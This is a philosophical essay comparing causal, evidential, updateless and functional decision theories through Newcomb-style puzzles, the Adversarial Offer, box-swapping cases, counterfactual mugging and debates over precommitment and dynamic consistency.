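Economists are used to such reversals. The blog post that treats Newcomb's problem as a standard time-consistency problem, like a central bank's, argues that they don't need to be fixed by a new decision theory. Its author thinks we can't say what an agent should do until we specify when the agent is deciding. On this view, looking for a rule that never produces reversals is like looking for one that guarantees every game a single equilibrium. We can get that result by restricting people's preferences or the situations they face, but not by giving them a better decision rule. The author calls the search a fool's errand but doesn't claim to have proved that it must fail.

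Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) write in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that most decision theorists likewise don't find CDT's reversal in Newcomb's problem a compelling argument against it. They cite works that advise committing early, including a book by James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT who also defends taking both boxes. They add that it would be hypocritical for a defender of EDT to object, because EDT reverses itself when the boxes are transparent. Defenders of either theory can point to an event that explains the reversal. The CDT agent loses her influence over box B when the predictor examines her, and the EDT agent's choice stops being evidence about the box when she sees inside it.

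The economist's claim is right about Ulysses, since no decision rule can satisfy both the preferences he has before hearing the song and those he has after. It is too strong for the hitchhiker, whose tastes don't change, because an updateless agent with constant tastes always carries out the plan it ranked first. But avoiding reversals this way sometimes requires an act such as taking a box with a visible bomb in it. Nobody has reason to accept that if reversals do no harm, so several of CDT's critics have tried to show that following its step-by-step advice can make an agent lose money without gaining anything in return.

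### The Adversarial Offer

Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since a CDT agent gains at least \$1,000 from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer devised a case in which such an agent ends up poorer. A seller offers two boxes at \$1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put \$3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way of choosing at random that she couldn't foresee.

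Whichever box he buys will hold \$3 with probability 0.25, so his expected result is

$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25.$$

An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. A CDT agent takes the contents as fixed and consults the beliefs he had before deciding. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box is full with probability $p_0 + p_2$ and the second with probability $p_0 + p_1$. These add up to $1 + p_0$, so at least one of them is $1/2$ or more. Buying that box looks to be worth at least

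$$0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.50,$$

and he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his own choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

Now suppose she makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel the offer if he pays her \$0.20. He can't commit himself on Monday to anything he will do on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Result for the buyer |
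|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay | Buys nothing | \$0 |
| Pays to cancel | No offer | −\$0.20 for certain |
| Refuses to pay | Buys a box | −\$0.25 on average |

A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. He predicts the result as an onlooker would, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays 20 cents to avoid the loss. He could have kept his money by doing nothing on either day. Any fault is in what he would do on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

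Oesterheld and Conitzer think this reversal is much worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, because no event between Monday and Tuesday explains it. The seller has already filled the boxes, and the buyer can't influence their contents on either day. On Monday the buyer predicts Tuesday's purchase as he would predict a stranger's, and on Tuesday he chooses it.

Being able to commit himself to any plan wouldn't help him. If he could settle on a whole plan on Monday, he would never choose to pay the 20 cents, because planning to buy nothing would leave him 20 cents better off whatever the seller had forecast. But one of the boxes would look like a bargain on Monday for the same reason as on Tuesday, so he would commit to buying it. He would then lose 25 cents on average instead of a certain 20.

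Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT that does whatever it would have committed to before the first decision. It avoids the certain loss, but it still buys a box when there is only one decision to make. It also gives odd weight to trivial choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. She takes only box B because her first decision came before the scan. If she had not had to decide about the peppermint, she would take both boxes.

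### Can CDT avoid buying a box?

A causal decision theorist might doubt that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she can tell which box he will buy 55% of the time, any prize between \$2 and about \$2.22 will tempt him and still make her a profit. As evidence that people are predictable enough for this, they cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

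In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz instead denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his version of CDT, an agent may choose an act only if it still looks best once she has settled on it. None of the buyer's options meets this condition. If he settles on either box, the other is probably full and that one probably isn't. If he settles on buying nothing, both are probably full. So he should remain undecided until something other than a reasoned choice determines what he does. If the seller can't predict what that will be, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

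Schwarz thinks that if she can foresee it, rationality may not require anything of the buyer on Tuesday. Paying 20 cents on Monday might then be sensible if the buyer expects to do something foolish, because it would protect him from an act that CDT never recommended.

This saves CDT from recommending the loss, but gives a predictable buyer no advice. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, the seller also punishes random choice by leaving both boxes empty if she expects it, and again no option still looks best once the buyer has settled on it. They mention another repair, in which the buyer has several rival estimates of what the boxes hold and judges each option by the estimate least favourable to it. Each box is probably empty on one of his estimates, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so even a successful argument from the Adversarial Offer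 doesn't commit anyone to taking only one there.

### Betting on the predictor

Arif Ahmed had already argued, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018), that CDT goes wrong over sequences of choices because of how it treats evidence. While choosing, an agent who follows CDT ignores what her act would indicate about things it doesn't cause. After acting, she relies on that same evidence in her next decision.

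In his *Newcomb Insurance*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds \$100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins \$25 if correct and loses \$75 if not, while a bet that it was inaccurate wins \$75 if correct and loses \$25 if not.

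| Boxes taken, then bet | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One, accurate | \$125 | −\$75 |
| One, inaccurate | \$75 | \$75 |
| Both, accurate | \$25 | \$25 |
| Both, inaccurate | \$175 | −\$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so she will bet on accuracy and end up in the first or third row. But whatever the forecast was, the fourth row is \$50 better than the first, and the second is \$50 better than the third. Causal decision theorists defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes by arguing that one shouldn't choose an act when an identifiable alternative is certain to do better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where CDT violates it.

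*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* replies that an agent should do as well as she can with what she controls, and at each stage she controls only her present act. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, an agent who takes one box can't make herself bet on inaccuracy later.

The reply is persuasive here, partly because the agent hasn't lost anything she could count on. If she takes one box and bets on accuracy, she will probably get \$125. If she carried out the supposedly better plan in the fourth row, the predictor would probably have foreseen that she would take both boxes, and she would lose \$25. The power to choose a whole plan could even hurt her. In a version where she may also toss a coin to choose her boxes, Schwarz finds that the only plan she could settle on is to toss the coin and bet on inaccuracy.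 The predictor can't foresee how the coin will land, so the opaque box is as likely to be empty as full, and the plan is worth \$75. If she chooses step by step, she can take one box, bet on accuracy and expect \$125.

Another of Ahmed's cases, *Psycho Insurance*, does contain a sure loss. As Schwarz describes it, pressing a button costs the agent \$1 if the predictor expected her to press it and earns her \$1 otherwise. She can then take a bet that pays \$0.50 if the prediction was accurate and costs \$1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses \$0.50 either way. A CDT agent who foresees that she will take the bet will press if she starts out thinking that the predictor probably expected her to. If she starts out thinking that the predictor probably didn't, she won't press and will probably gain \$0.50 from the bet. So some versions of CDT permit the loss, but CDT doesn't lead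 every agent into it.

### Paying to swap boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case in which a causal decision theorist pays regardless of what she believes about her own choice. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has forecast which of three boxes she will end up with.

| Forecast | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$0 | \$100 | −\$100 |
| B | −\$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
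| C | \$100 | −\$100 | \$0 |

She picks A. An assistant then offers to swap it for B in return for \$60, with C no longer available. Since she will end up with A or B, the chance that the predictor expected C is 10%. If the forecast was A or B, box B is worth \$100 more than box A. If it was C, box B is worth \$200 less. The swap is therefore worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 70$$

dollars to her, and she pays. Had she picked B, she would have paid to swap it for C, and had she picked C, she would have paid to swap it for A. The box she ends up with is worth \$0 on average, so she loses \$60 on average each time she plays. An agent who keeps her first box breaks even.

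Gallow accepts CDT's verdict on the swap and defends it by treating the case as a tragedy of the commons within one person. The agent when she picks the box and the agent when she considers the swap are like two people who each choose sensibly but together do badly. She would avoid this if she could bind her later self. Gallow thinks the causalist can't give the usual reply, that the predictor gave her worse opportunities, because an agent who never swapped would do better in the same situation.

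Schwarz also accepts the swap, but he doubts that the case is a tragedy of the commons. Herders ruin a common pasture because each cares about his own animals, whereas both stages of this agent want the same total to be as large as possible. People who share one aim can't produce such a tragedy. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor never errs, a CDT agent's first box always contains a bill for \$100, because the predictor foresaw the swap, while an EDT agent's first box is empty.

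Schwarz is right that the two stages don't have conflicting aims. But the agent who paid \$60 for box B could have picked it at the start and kept it, and it would have held the same amount, so bad luck with the forecast doesn't explain her \$60 loss. If she could choose the box and whether to swap it as a single plan, she would never plan to swap.

### EDT has losing sequences too

Gallow also describes an evidential decision theorist who pays for nothing. She is playing on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, and must take one of two boxes, L or M. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has forecast her choice. If the forecast was L, box L holds \$100 and box M holds \$110. Otherwise L is empty and M holds \$10. She values L at \$90 and M at $0.1 \times 110 + 0.9 \times 10 = 20$ dollars, so she plans to take L.

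Oliver can see into the boxes and offers to tell her what they hold. M always holds \$10 more than L, so if she listened she would take M, whatever he said. She will give up \$60 of his money to keep him quiet, because L minus \$60 is still worth \$30 to her, while M is worth only \$20. If she could have listened and still taken L, Oliver would have been \$60 better off whatever was in the boxes. Like the buyer on Monday, she pays because she predicts what she would later choose.

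Some philosophers instead compare decision rules by who ends up richer on average, as one-boxers do when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich. Ian Wells answered with a two-stage problem in which EDT agents predictably end up with less than CDT agents. Ahmed objected that the two kinds of agent don't start in the same position, since each knows it will follow its own theory later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that this is equally true of Newcomb's problem, where the EDT agent expects a full box and the CDT agent an empty one. He also offers a game in which Ahmed's objection doesn't arise.

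A demon predicts the chooser's whole plan. Someone then tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the chooser but not to the demon. The chooser says "up" or "down" in public, and the demon guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin and signal | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she says "down", the demon will have expected it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "up", the demon will have expected "up" after both heads and tails and must guess blindly, which gives her 34 on average. So she says "down". But because she says "down" after tails, her "up" after heads reveals how the coin landed, so the demon guesses correctly and she gets 40. Her average over heads and tails is 42.

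Versions of CDT disagree about what to do after tails. Under Gallow's version, the agent says "up". The demon then learns nothing from the signal, the four "up" payoffs are equally likely, and their average is 127. Before the demon made its forecast, an EDT agent would have given up as much as 85 to bind herself to say "up" after tails.

If we lower the prize of 400 to 50, both agents choose as before, but the causal agent now averages 39.5 and the EDT agent still averages 42. So the ranking depends on a prize that neither agent considers after tails, because it is no longer available. Weatherson takes this to show that EDT's defenders can't consistently appeal to average winnings, since by their own theory an agent should consider only what can still happen. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false. His argument also doesn't apply to theories on which agents evaluate the whole plan. For example,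 an updateless agent would say "up" after tails with the prize at 400 and "down" with the prize at 50.

### A more general result

Rothfus (2018), in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, used an example from Brian Skyrms to argue that evidentialists fare little better than causalists at staying dynamically consistent. A 2024 article with the same title generalises the point. The charges against CDT and EDT rest on certain assumptions about what an agent believes, and under those assumptions every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar charges.

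If so, a defender of EDT gains little by showing that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, and vice versa. A theory on which agents always carry out their best initial plan must violate at least one of the postulates, all of which are attractive.

Another response is to reject the assumptions about belief. Rothfus's *Academic CV* summarises a dissertation that proposes a principle called *Autonomy*, which says that a rational agent treats her acts as evidence only for what she thinks they cause. Rothfus proves that causal decision theorists who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent. Their choices also coincide with those of EDT, because such an agent would never think that leaving box A behind showed that box B was full. But Autonomy is a demanding requirement for agents whom others can predict. If the buyer were a computer program and the seller had read its code, the program would have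 excellent evidence that its choice matched her forecast, and it is hard to see why rationality should require it to think otherwise.

### Which kind of consistency does a loss support?

People who call a rule dynamically inconsistent may have any of several principles in mind. Schwarz distinguishes a number of them, and three matter most here:

- *Implementation*: if an agent could rationally choose a plan in advance, she can rationally carry out every step of it.
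- *Combination*: if each of her acts is rational when she does it, together they form a plan that she could rationally have chosen.
- *Continuation*: if a plan was rational to choose at the start, the rest of it is still rational to choose after she has carried out the first part.

The hitchhiker who follows CDT violates implementation when judged from the desert, but she never gives up money for nothing. Her case shows only that she would benefit from being able to bind herself, which causal decision theorists already accept.

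Violating continuation may even earn an agent more money. In Schwarz's *Two Buttons*, the predictor has certainly foreseen what the agent will do. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets \$15 for pressing neither and \$12 otherwise. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets \$10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only plan that still looks best once the agent has settled on it is to press both, for \$10. But after pressing the first button, she can settle on leaving the second alone, expect the predictor to have foreseen this, and get \$12. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, she should do so. A more permissive version allows her to press both as planned, and Schwarz proves that this version never violates continuation.

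The certain losses count against combination. When the buyer pays 20 cents on Monday, he follows a course he would never have planned, because refusing and then buying nothing is better by any standard. A causalist can see that this alternative leaves him 20 cents richer whatever the seller forecast, and an evidentialist can see that people who take it end up 20 cents richer. The same is true of the \$60 that Gallow's agent pays to swap boxes, and of the \$60 that the EDT agent takes from Oliver. Newcomb Insurance violates combination too, but there the two standards rank the plans differently, so the violation is much weaker evidence of a fault.

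Even if everyone agrees that the agent suffers a loss, it discredits the rule only if a single standard applies to the agent's choices on different days. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, follows Hedden in denying that one does. On that view, a person isn't a unified decision-maker across time, so the buyer on Monday has no more control over Tuesday's buyer than over anyone else. Greene objects to the special status that standard decision theory gives to the moment of choice, and would assess the two days together. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, gets the offer on Monday in his place. She pays the 20 cents because she knows what he will do on Tuesday. Few people would blame her for that, though they might well criticise her husband.

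## Is one general precommitment the same as needing none?

The hitchhiker and the chooser in Newcomb's problem each wanted a way to bind themselves on one occasion. A CDT agent might instead make a single resolution always to act as she would have wished to bind herself to act. She would then pay the driver, leave box A behind and refuse to pay blackmailers. If CDT with this resolution leads to the same acts as functional decision theory, there seems to be no need for a new theory.

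But suppose the hitchhiker first hears of the idea at the cash machine. It appeals to her, because every driver she meets from now on will see from her face that she pays. The driver who brought her here has already made his decision, though. Including him would cost her \$1,000 and make the resolution no more effective on later drivers. So if she follows CDT, she will make an exception for him.

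### The cut-off date

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the online reference site Arbital, describes this exception for an agent who can rewrite how she makes decisions. (Arbital uses "logical decision theory" for the family that includes functional and updateless decision theory.) Suppose a CDT agent gains this power at 7 a.m. She will want to take only box B if the predictor examines her after 7, and both boxes if he examined her before.

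Suppose she will face two Newcomb problems at 9 a.m. An early predictor examined her at 6 and has already filled his box B or left it empty. A late predictor will examine her at 8. Each is right 99% of the time about what she will do at 9, so the early predictor has allowed for the rewrite. At 7, she assigns probability $q$ to the early predictor's box B being full. She treats $q$ as fixed because nothing she does can change what is in that box.

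| With the early predictor | With the late predictor | Value by CDT at 7 a.m. | Average winnings of agents with this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | Only box B | $1{,}000{,}000q + 990{,}000$ | \$1,980,000 |
| Both boxes | Only box B | $1{,}000{,}000q + 991{,}000$ | \$1,001,000 |
| Only box B | Both boxes | $1{,}000{,}000q + 11{,}000$ | \$1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1{,}000{,}000q + 12{,}000$ | \$22,000 |

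She decides to take both boxes from the early predictor and only box B from the late one. Whatever $q$ is, this looks \$1,000 better to her than taking only box B from each. Yet agents who take only box B from each end up \$979,000 richer on average.

Arbital gives a parallel example with a selfish clone. If someone clones the agent after 7, she will cooperate with her clone in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rewrite shaped them both. If the cloning happened at 6, she will defect, even though the clone rewrites itself in exactly the same way when it gets the chance.

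The cut-off depends on what the rewrite can affect, and the clock time is only a stand-in for that. A predictor who makes his forecast at 9 from a scan he took at 6 counts as early, because the rewrite can't change the scan. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that the rewritten agent creates will keep the original cut-off.

The exception can also leave an agent open to blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an artificial agent that plays the stock market and a researcher who has obtained its source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them \$150 million unless the agent sends him \$100 million, and he releases it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. In a version called *Retro Blackmail*, he gets the code before the agent can rewrite itself. Under CDT, nothing the agent does now can change what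 he has read, so rewriting itself to refuse would only raise its loss from \$100 million to \$150 million if he releases the virus. The rewritten agent therefore still pays, and it might even pay to stop someone from patching it to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that CDT recommends giving up CDT for future dilemmas but keeping it for those already under way. Arbital compares this to a theory of knowledge with sensible rules of evidence for everything except what Fred from accounting says, which one should simply believe. A causal theorist can answer that the cut-off between future and current dilemmas isn't arbitrary in this way, because it marks the limit of what an agent can influence by changing its decision theory.

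That is a good answer at 7 a.m. By 9, the agent can influence neither predictor. If she decided again using CDT, she would take both boxes from each, and if she used FDT, she would take only box B from each. Instead, she treats the two predictors differently because she is carrying out at 9 what she chose at 7, so her general resolution is a form of binding. An agent who relies on it still needs precommitment, though she may need it only once.

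### Commitments that influence nobody's forecast

DiGiovanni (2023) makes the same distinction in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A causal agent may commit to acts that FDT would recommend when the commitment changes how others expect her to behave. It doesn't follow that she will act that way when a commitment would change nobody's expectations.

A commenter on the post presses the point with a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, he gives her \$10,000, but only if he predicted that she would have paid on tails. Before he makes his prediction, a commitment to pay is worth

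$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars to her if he never errs. The commenter argues that a CDT agent would therefore commit to paying, or would commit more broadly to paying in all such cases if she didn't know that this one was coming. DiGiovanni has a different agent in mind, one who had no earlier chance to commit and simply finds the predictor asking for \$100. Paying would cost her the money and get her nothing.

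The commenter also suspects DiGiovanni of defending CDT while claiming the benefits of a rival theory. If CDT agents do as well as their rivals only by committing to act like them, the rival theory seems to be the better one. DiGiovanni compares such an agent to a consequentialist who keeps certain rules because keeping them has the best results. She is still a consequentialist, even if she sometimes does what isn't best at the moment.

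The comparison is fair to the agent with the two predictors. She chose her rule at 7 by CDT's standard, and her exception for the early predictor shows that she never adopted a different standard. But this also means that CDT with a general resolution is not the same theory as FDT. DiGiovanni thinks that competition favours agents whom others treat well after observing them, but gives no advantage to paying when nobody's forecast depended on the commitment. The early predictor is harder to dismiss, because his forecast is accurate and the agent loses a great deal by ignoring it.

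### Spohn's early decision

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks a causal theorist can take only box B without appealing to any cut-off. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, and used to answer "why aren't you rich?" by saying that nobody can help it if irrationality pays. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he writes that this answer had come to sound self-pitying to him.

He argues that the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem shows the act but leaves out the decision that causes it. Ellery Eells had already added the decision, along with some earlier cause that explains why forecasts and acts match. Spohn removes this earlier cause and lets the decision itself explain the match:

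```
Eells
earlier cause ──→ forecast
earlier cause ──→ decision ──→ act

Spohn
decision ──→ forecast
decision ──→ act
```

In Eells's graph, an agent who knows what she has decided learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she takes both boxes. In Spohn's graph, deciding to take only box B causes the predictor to fill it, so one-boxing is the better decision by CDT's own standard. Every arrow represents ordinary causation, and none runs backwards in time.

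Spohn treats smoking the same way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he sees no point in abstaining. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

Spohn's graph fits the toxin puzzle well. The billionaire asks for a decision by midnight, and the scanner reads it, so a decision to drink causes both the reward and the drinking. An agent who thinks the money is worth a day's illness decides to drink. The next day she drinks without thinking about it again, because Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider.

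The graph fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has left. Spohn suggests that she was committed to taking only box B all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. In the same way, people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having asked themselves the question. He admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account.

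In the online discussion *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, one contributor objects that Spohn assumes agents can precommit without arguing for it. The objector says that when the time comes, the agent still has to decide whether to follow through, and her past commitment is "nothing more than a suggestion". Another contributor answers with a short program that stores its earlier decisions and looks them up before working out a new one. A third describes stopping to rest on a planned 100-mile trip so that the determination to finish could overcome tiredness. The objector replies that this traveller still made the final decision at the stop.

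The program shows that an agent can precommit. But it gets the million by retrieving a stored answer, so it has bound itself, and causal theorists already agree that binding oneself before the forecast is rational. For someone who first hears of the problem at the boxes, Spohn has to say that her rationality had already committed her to taking one box. If rationality requires taking both, as most causal theorists believe, it would have committed her to taking both, and the predictor would have foreseen that. Spohn's argument therefore assumes that taking one box is rational in the case where the two sides disagree.

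As one contributor points out, Spohn's theory resembles Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, since both add a node upstream of the act in the causal graph. Spohn adds a decision, which happens in the agent's head at a particular time and must precede the forecast to cause it. Yudkowsky adds the output of a calculation, which has no date, so a timeless agent need not have been committed all along.

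### Leaving the word "rational" to ordinary decision theory

Elias Schmied would keep these acts but describe them differently. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, he invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Ordinary decision theory would still determine which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational. A committed hitchhiker pays out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied treats this loyalty as a separate norm and thinks people can acquire it, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before.

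Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good because it covers only acts it would have been good to commit to. A CDT agent needn't agree. At 7 a.m., she would rather make the commitment with an exception for the early predictor, because she expects to get \$1,000 more that way. A reader of the essay similarly objects that the commitment would make people updateless only about what they learn after making it.

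Schmied replies in a footnote that this difference hardly matters for human beings, because to exploit it, someone would have had to study a person before she made the commitment, and closely enough to tell whether she would make it or adopt FDT outright. The reply is reasonable for strangers and drivers, but it doesn't apply to the trading agent whose source code the researcher already has.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objects to giving up the word "rational". He argues that what is rational is a central part of what one should do. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to concede that people should force themselves to be irrational unless someone has first ruled out a more elegant account, on which they should always do what is rational. He considers finding such an account a core goal of the research. He also fears that the compromise would win more followers at first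 but leave people more confused in the long run.

Schmied answers that rationality may have two sides. Theories already differ in how an agent supposes that she takes an option and in whether she takes her observations as given, and the great commitment concerns only her observations. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the essay, instead thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT the rational procedure for choosing acts. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the rational procedure doesn't always produce the rational act. Schmied doesn't favour commitment theory himself, but offers it as a bridge between the two camps. He expects it to fail in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

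Dai's objection doesn't show that a single account exists, and someone convinced that paying at the cash machine is irrational will think little is lost without one. But the appeal to loyalty has a problem too. If the hitchhiker values loyalty more than \$1,000, she is in the position MacIntosh described, and paying is already rational under ordinary decision theory. If she doesn't, she needs another reason to pay, or a commitment so strong that she no longer has a choice. Arbital finds the same split in CDT, which would leave two subjects to study: rational decisions, and the complicated irrational procedure that a rational agent would impose on her future self. A logical decision theorist needs to study only the first. Arbital acknowledges that simplicity and stability aren't enough, since a rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option has both.

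### A predictor who rewards two-boxers

Everyone who recommends a general commitment assumes that it will do more good than harm. Schwarz questions this with a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the transparent one holds \$1,000. But a demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original problem. If it predicted that she would take both boxes there, it put a million dollars in the opaque box. Otherwise it left the box empty.

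Everyone should take both boxes in front of the demon. If the demon never errs, agents who would also take both in Newcomb's problem get \$1,001,000, and agents who would take only box B there get \$1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon is more far-fetched than the usual predictor.

Suppose an agent gives probability $f$ to meeting Newcomb's predictor and $r$ to meeting the demon, and both are 99% accurate. Being disposed to take only box B in Newcomb's problem gains her \$979,000 if she meets the predictor and loses her \$980,000 if she meets the demon. On average it is worth

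$$979{,}000f - 980{,}000r,$$

so she should want the disposition only if she thinks Newcomb's predictor at least slightly more likely than the demon.

Newcomb's Revenge is fair by the standard that Arbital attributes to FDT, though some defenders of FDT might call the demon unfair. By that standard, a problem is fair if its payoffs depend only on how the agent is disposed to behave, in this or any other situation. Newcomb's Revenge qualifies because the demon doesn't care how the agent reaches her choice. By the standard that Arbital attributes to CDT, payoffs must depend only on the physical act, which makes both Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's problem unfair.

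The claim that such demons are rare is more convincing. One of Schwarz's readers points out that people constantly decide how far to trust someone by judging her character, and that hardly anyone rewards a person for being likely to betray them. Schwarz doubts that everyday cases have the structure of Newcomb's problem, since real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation. DiGiovanni has similar doubts. A job candidate who resolves to be bold makes a better impression because the resolution causes her to act confidently. Even if both are right, a reputation for keeping agreements benefits people far more often than a reputation for breaking them.

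The demon also poses no special problem for an updateless agent. She evaluates whole plans, and her plan for Newcomb's problem affects what the demon does. If she had thought the demon more likely from the start, she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well. The general resolution is equally flexible, since an agent who follows it does what she would have wished to bind herself to do. As a result, an agent using either the resolution or the updateless procedure can't conclude that she should take only box B until she has some idea of which predictors she might meet.

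### Where the acts differ

CDT with a general resolution has a narrow and a wide version. The narrow version is the resolution a CDT agent would choose at 7 a.m., including its cut-off. In the wide version, which has no cut-off, the agent considers what she would have wished to bind herself to do at any earlier time. In both versions, she judges a commitment by what it would have caused.

| Situation | Narrow resolution | Wide resolution | FDT |
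|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor examines her after 7 | Only box B | Only box B | Only box B |
| Predictor examined her before 7 | Both boxes | Only box B | Only box B |
| Blackmailer copied her code before 7 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone made after 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone made before 7 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
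| Prisoner's dilemma with a stranger who reasons exactly as she does | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

The wide resolution leads her to cooperate with the earlier clone because, before the cloning, she would have wished for a commitment that both of them would inherit. The stranger could never have inherited a commitment from her. To cooperate with the stranger, she has to change how she supposes that she takes an option, and no resolution to act as her past self would have wished will change that. Schmied accepts this and leaves such cases to the older dispute between CDT and EDT.

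When the predictor examines her after 7, the three approaches lead to the same act and money if the resolution was free and she made it in time. Their accounts of the act still differ. An agent with the narrow resolution carries out an earlier choice, an agent with Schmied's loyalty does something she considers irrational, and an FDT agent makes a rational choice on the spot.

The wide resolution comes closest to the updateless procedure, but CDT gives the agent no reason to adopt it, because she prefers the narrow version whenever she thinks someone may already have examined her. Following it is also hard to describe as loyalty to a past self when the predictor made his forecast before she was born. She then has no earlier wish to honour and must ask which plan would have looked best from a point of view she never occupied. An updateless agent asks the same question without calling the answer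 a commitment.

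## What still calls for commitment when the procedure is updateless?

An updateless agent follows the plan that looks best from an earlier state of belief, so she has to know which earlier state to use. The choice hardly matters for the hitchhiker, since paying looks best from any point in the desert. It matters more in counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for \$100 if a coin lands tails and would have given \$10,000 on heads to anyone disposed to pay.

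*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent has no ordinary reason to pay. She first hears of the deal after the coin has landed tails, so she had no chance to commit herself earlier, for example by signing a contract to lose \$1,000 if she refused. She will also never meet the predictor again. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose disposition to pay saved her life, this agent has gained nothing from being disposed to pay. By Gauthier's 1994 test she should refuse, because paying leaves her \$100 worse off than if she had never had that disposition. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a plan to pay was worth \$4,950 in expectation.

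One of Nesov's readers offers an analogy that makes paying the predictor seem less strange. While you are out, a neighbour buys you a \$100 lottery ticket with an even chance of winning \$10,000. It loses, and he asks for his \$100. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was a good buy. But they may be paying to protect the friendship, and the neighbour, unlike the predictor, might have given you the winnings even if you would have refused to pay for a losing ticket.

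### Which earlier beliefs?

Another reader imagines a rival predictor, who asks for nothing and gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose a closed box is equally likely to contain either predictor.

| What the agent takes as given | Value of a disposition to pay | Value of a disposition to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is in the box | \$2,475 | \$5,000 |
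| The first predictor is in the box | \$4,950 | \$0 |
| The first predictor is in the box, and the coin landed tails | −\$100 | \$0 |

She should pay only if she judges from the middle row, where she has updated on which predictor she met but not on the coin. If she disregards the rival because the first predictor has appeared, she needs a reason not to update on the coin as well.

A defender of updateless choice can reply that the rival is improbable. If the agent gave the rival a probability below about 0.33 before the box opened, then she should pay according to the first row too. This is a fair reply to the example, as it was to Schwarz's demon. But whether she should pay then depends on her initial probabilities, which the updateless formulas take as given.

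### Learning and committing

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that keeping to a prior means giving up the benefits of learning to get those of commitment. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is even. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so she values a plan to pay at \$4,950. If she calculates it, finds that it is even and acts on that knowledge, she will refuse to pay. Yet knowing more mathematics would help her in many other situations.

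Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she reacts to news as her past self would have wanted. Dai's agent with the urn uses ordinary information this way.

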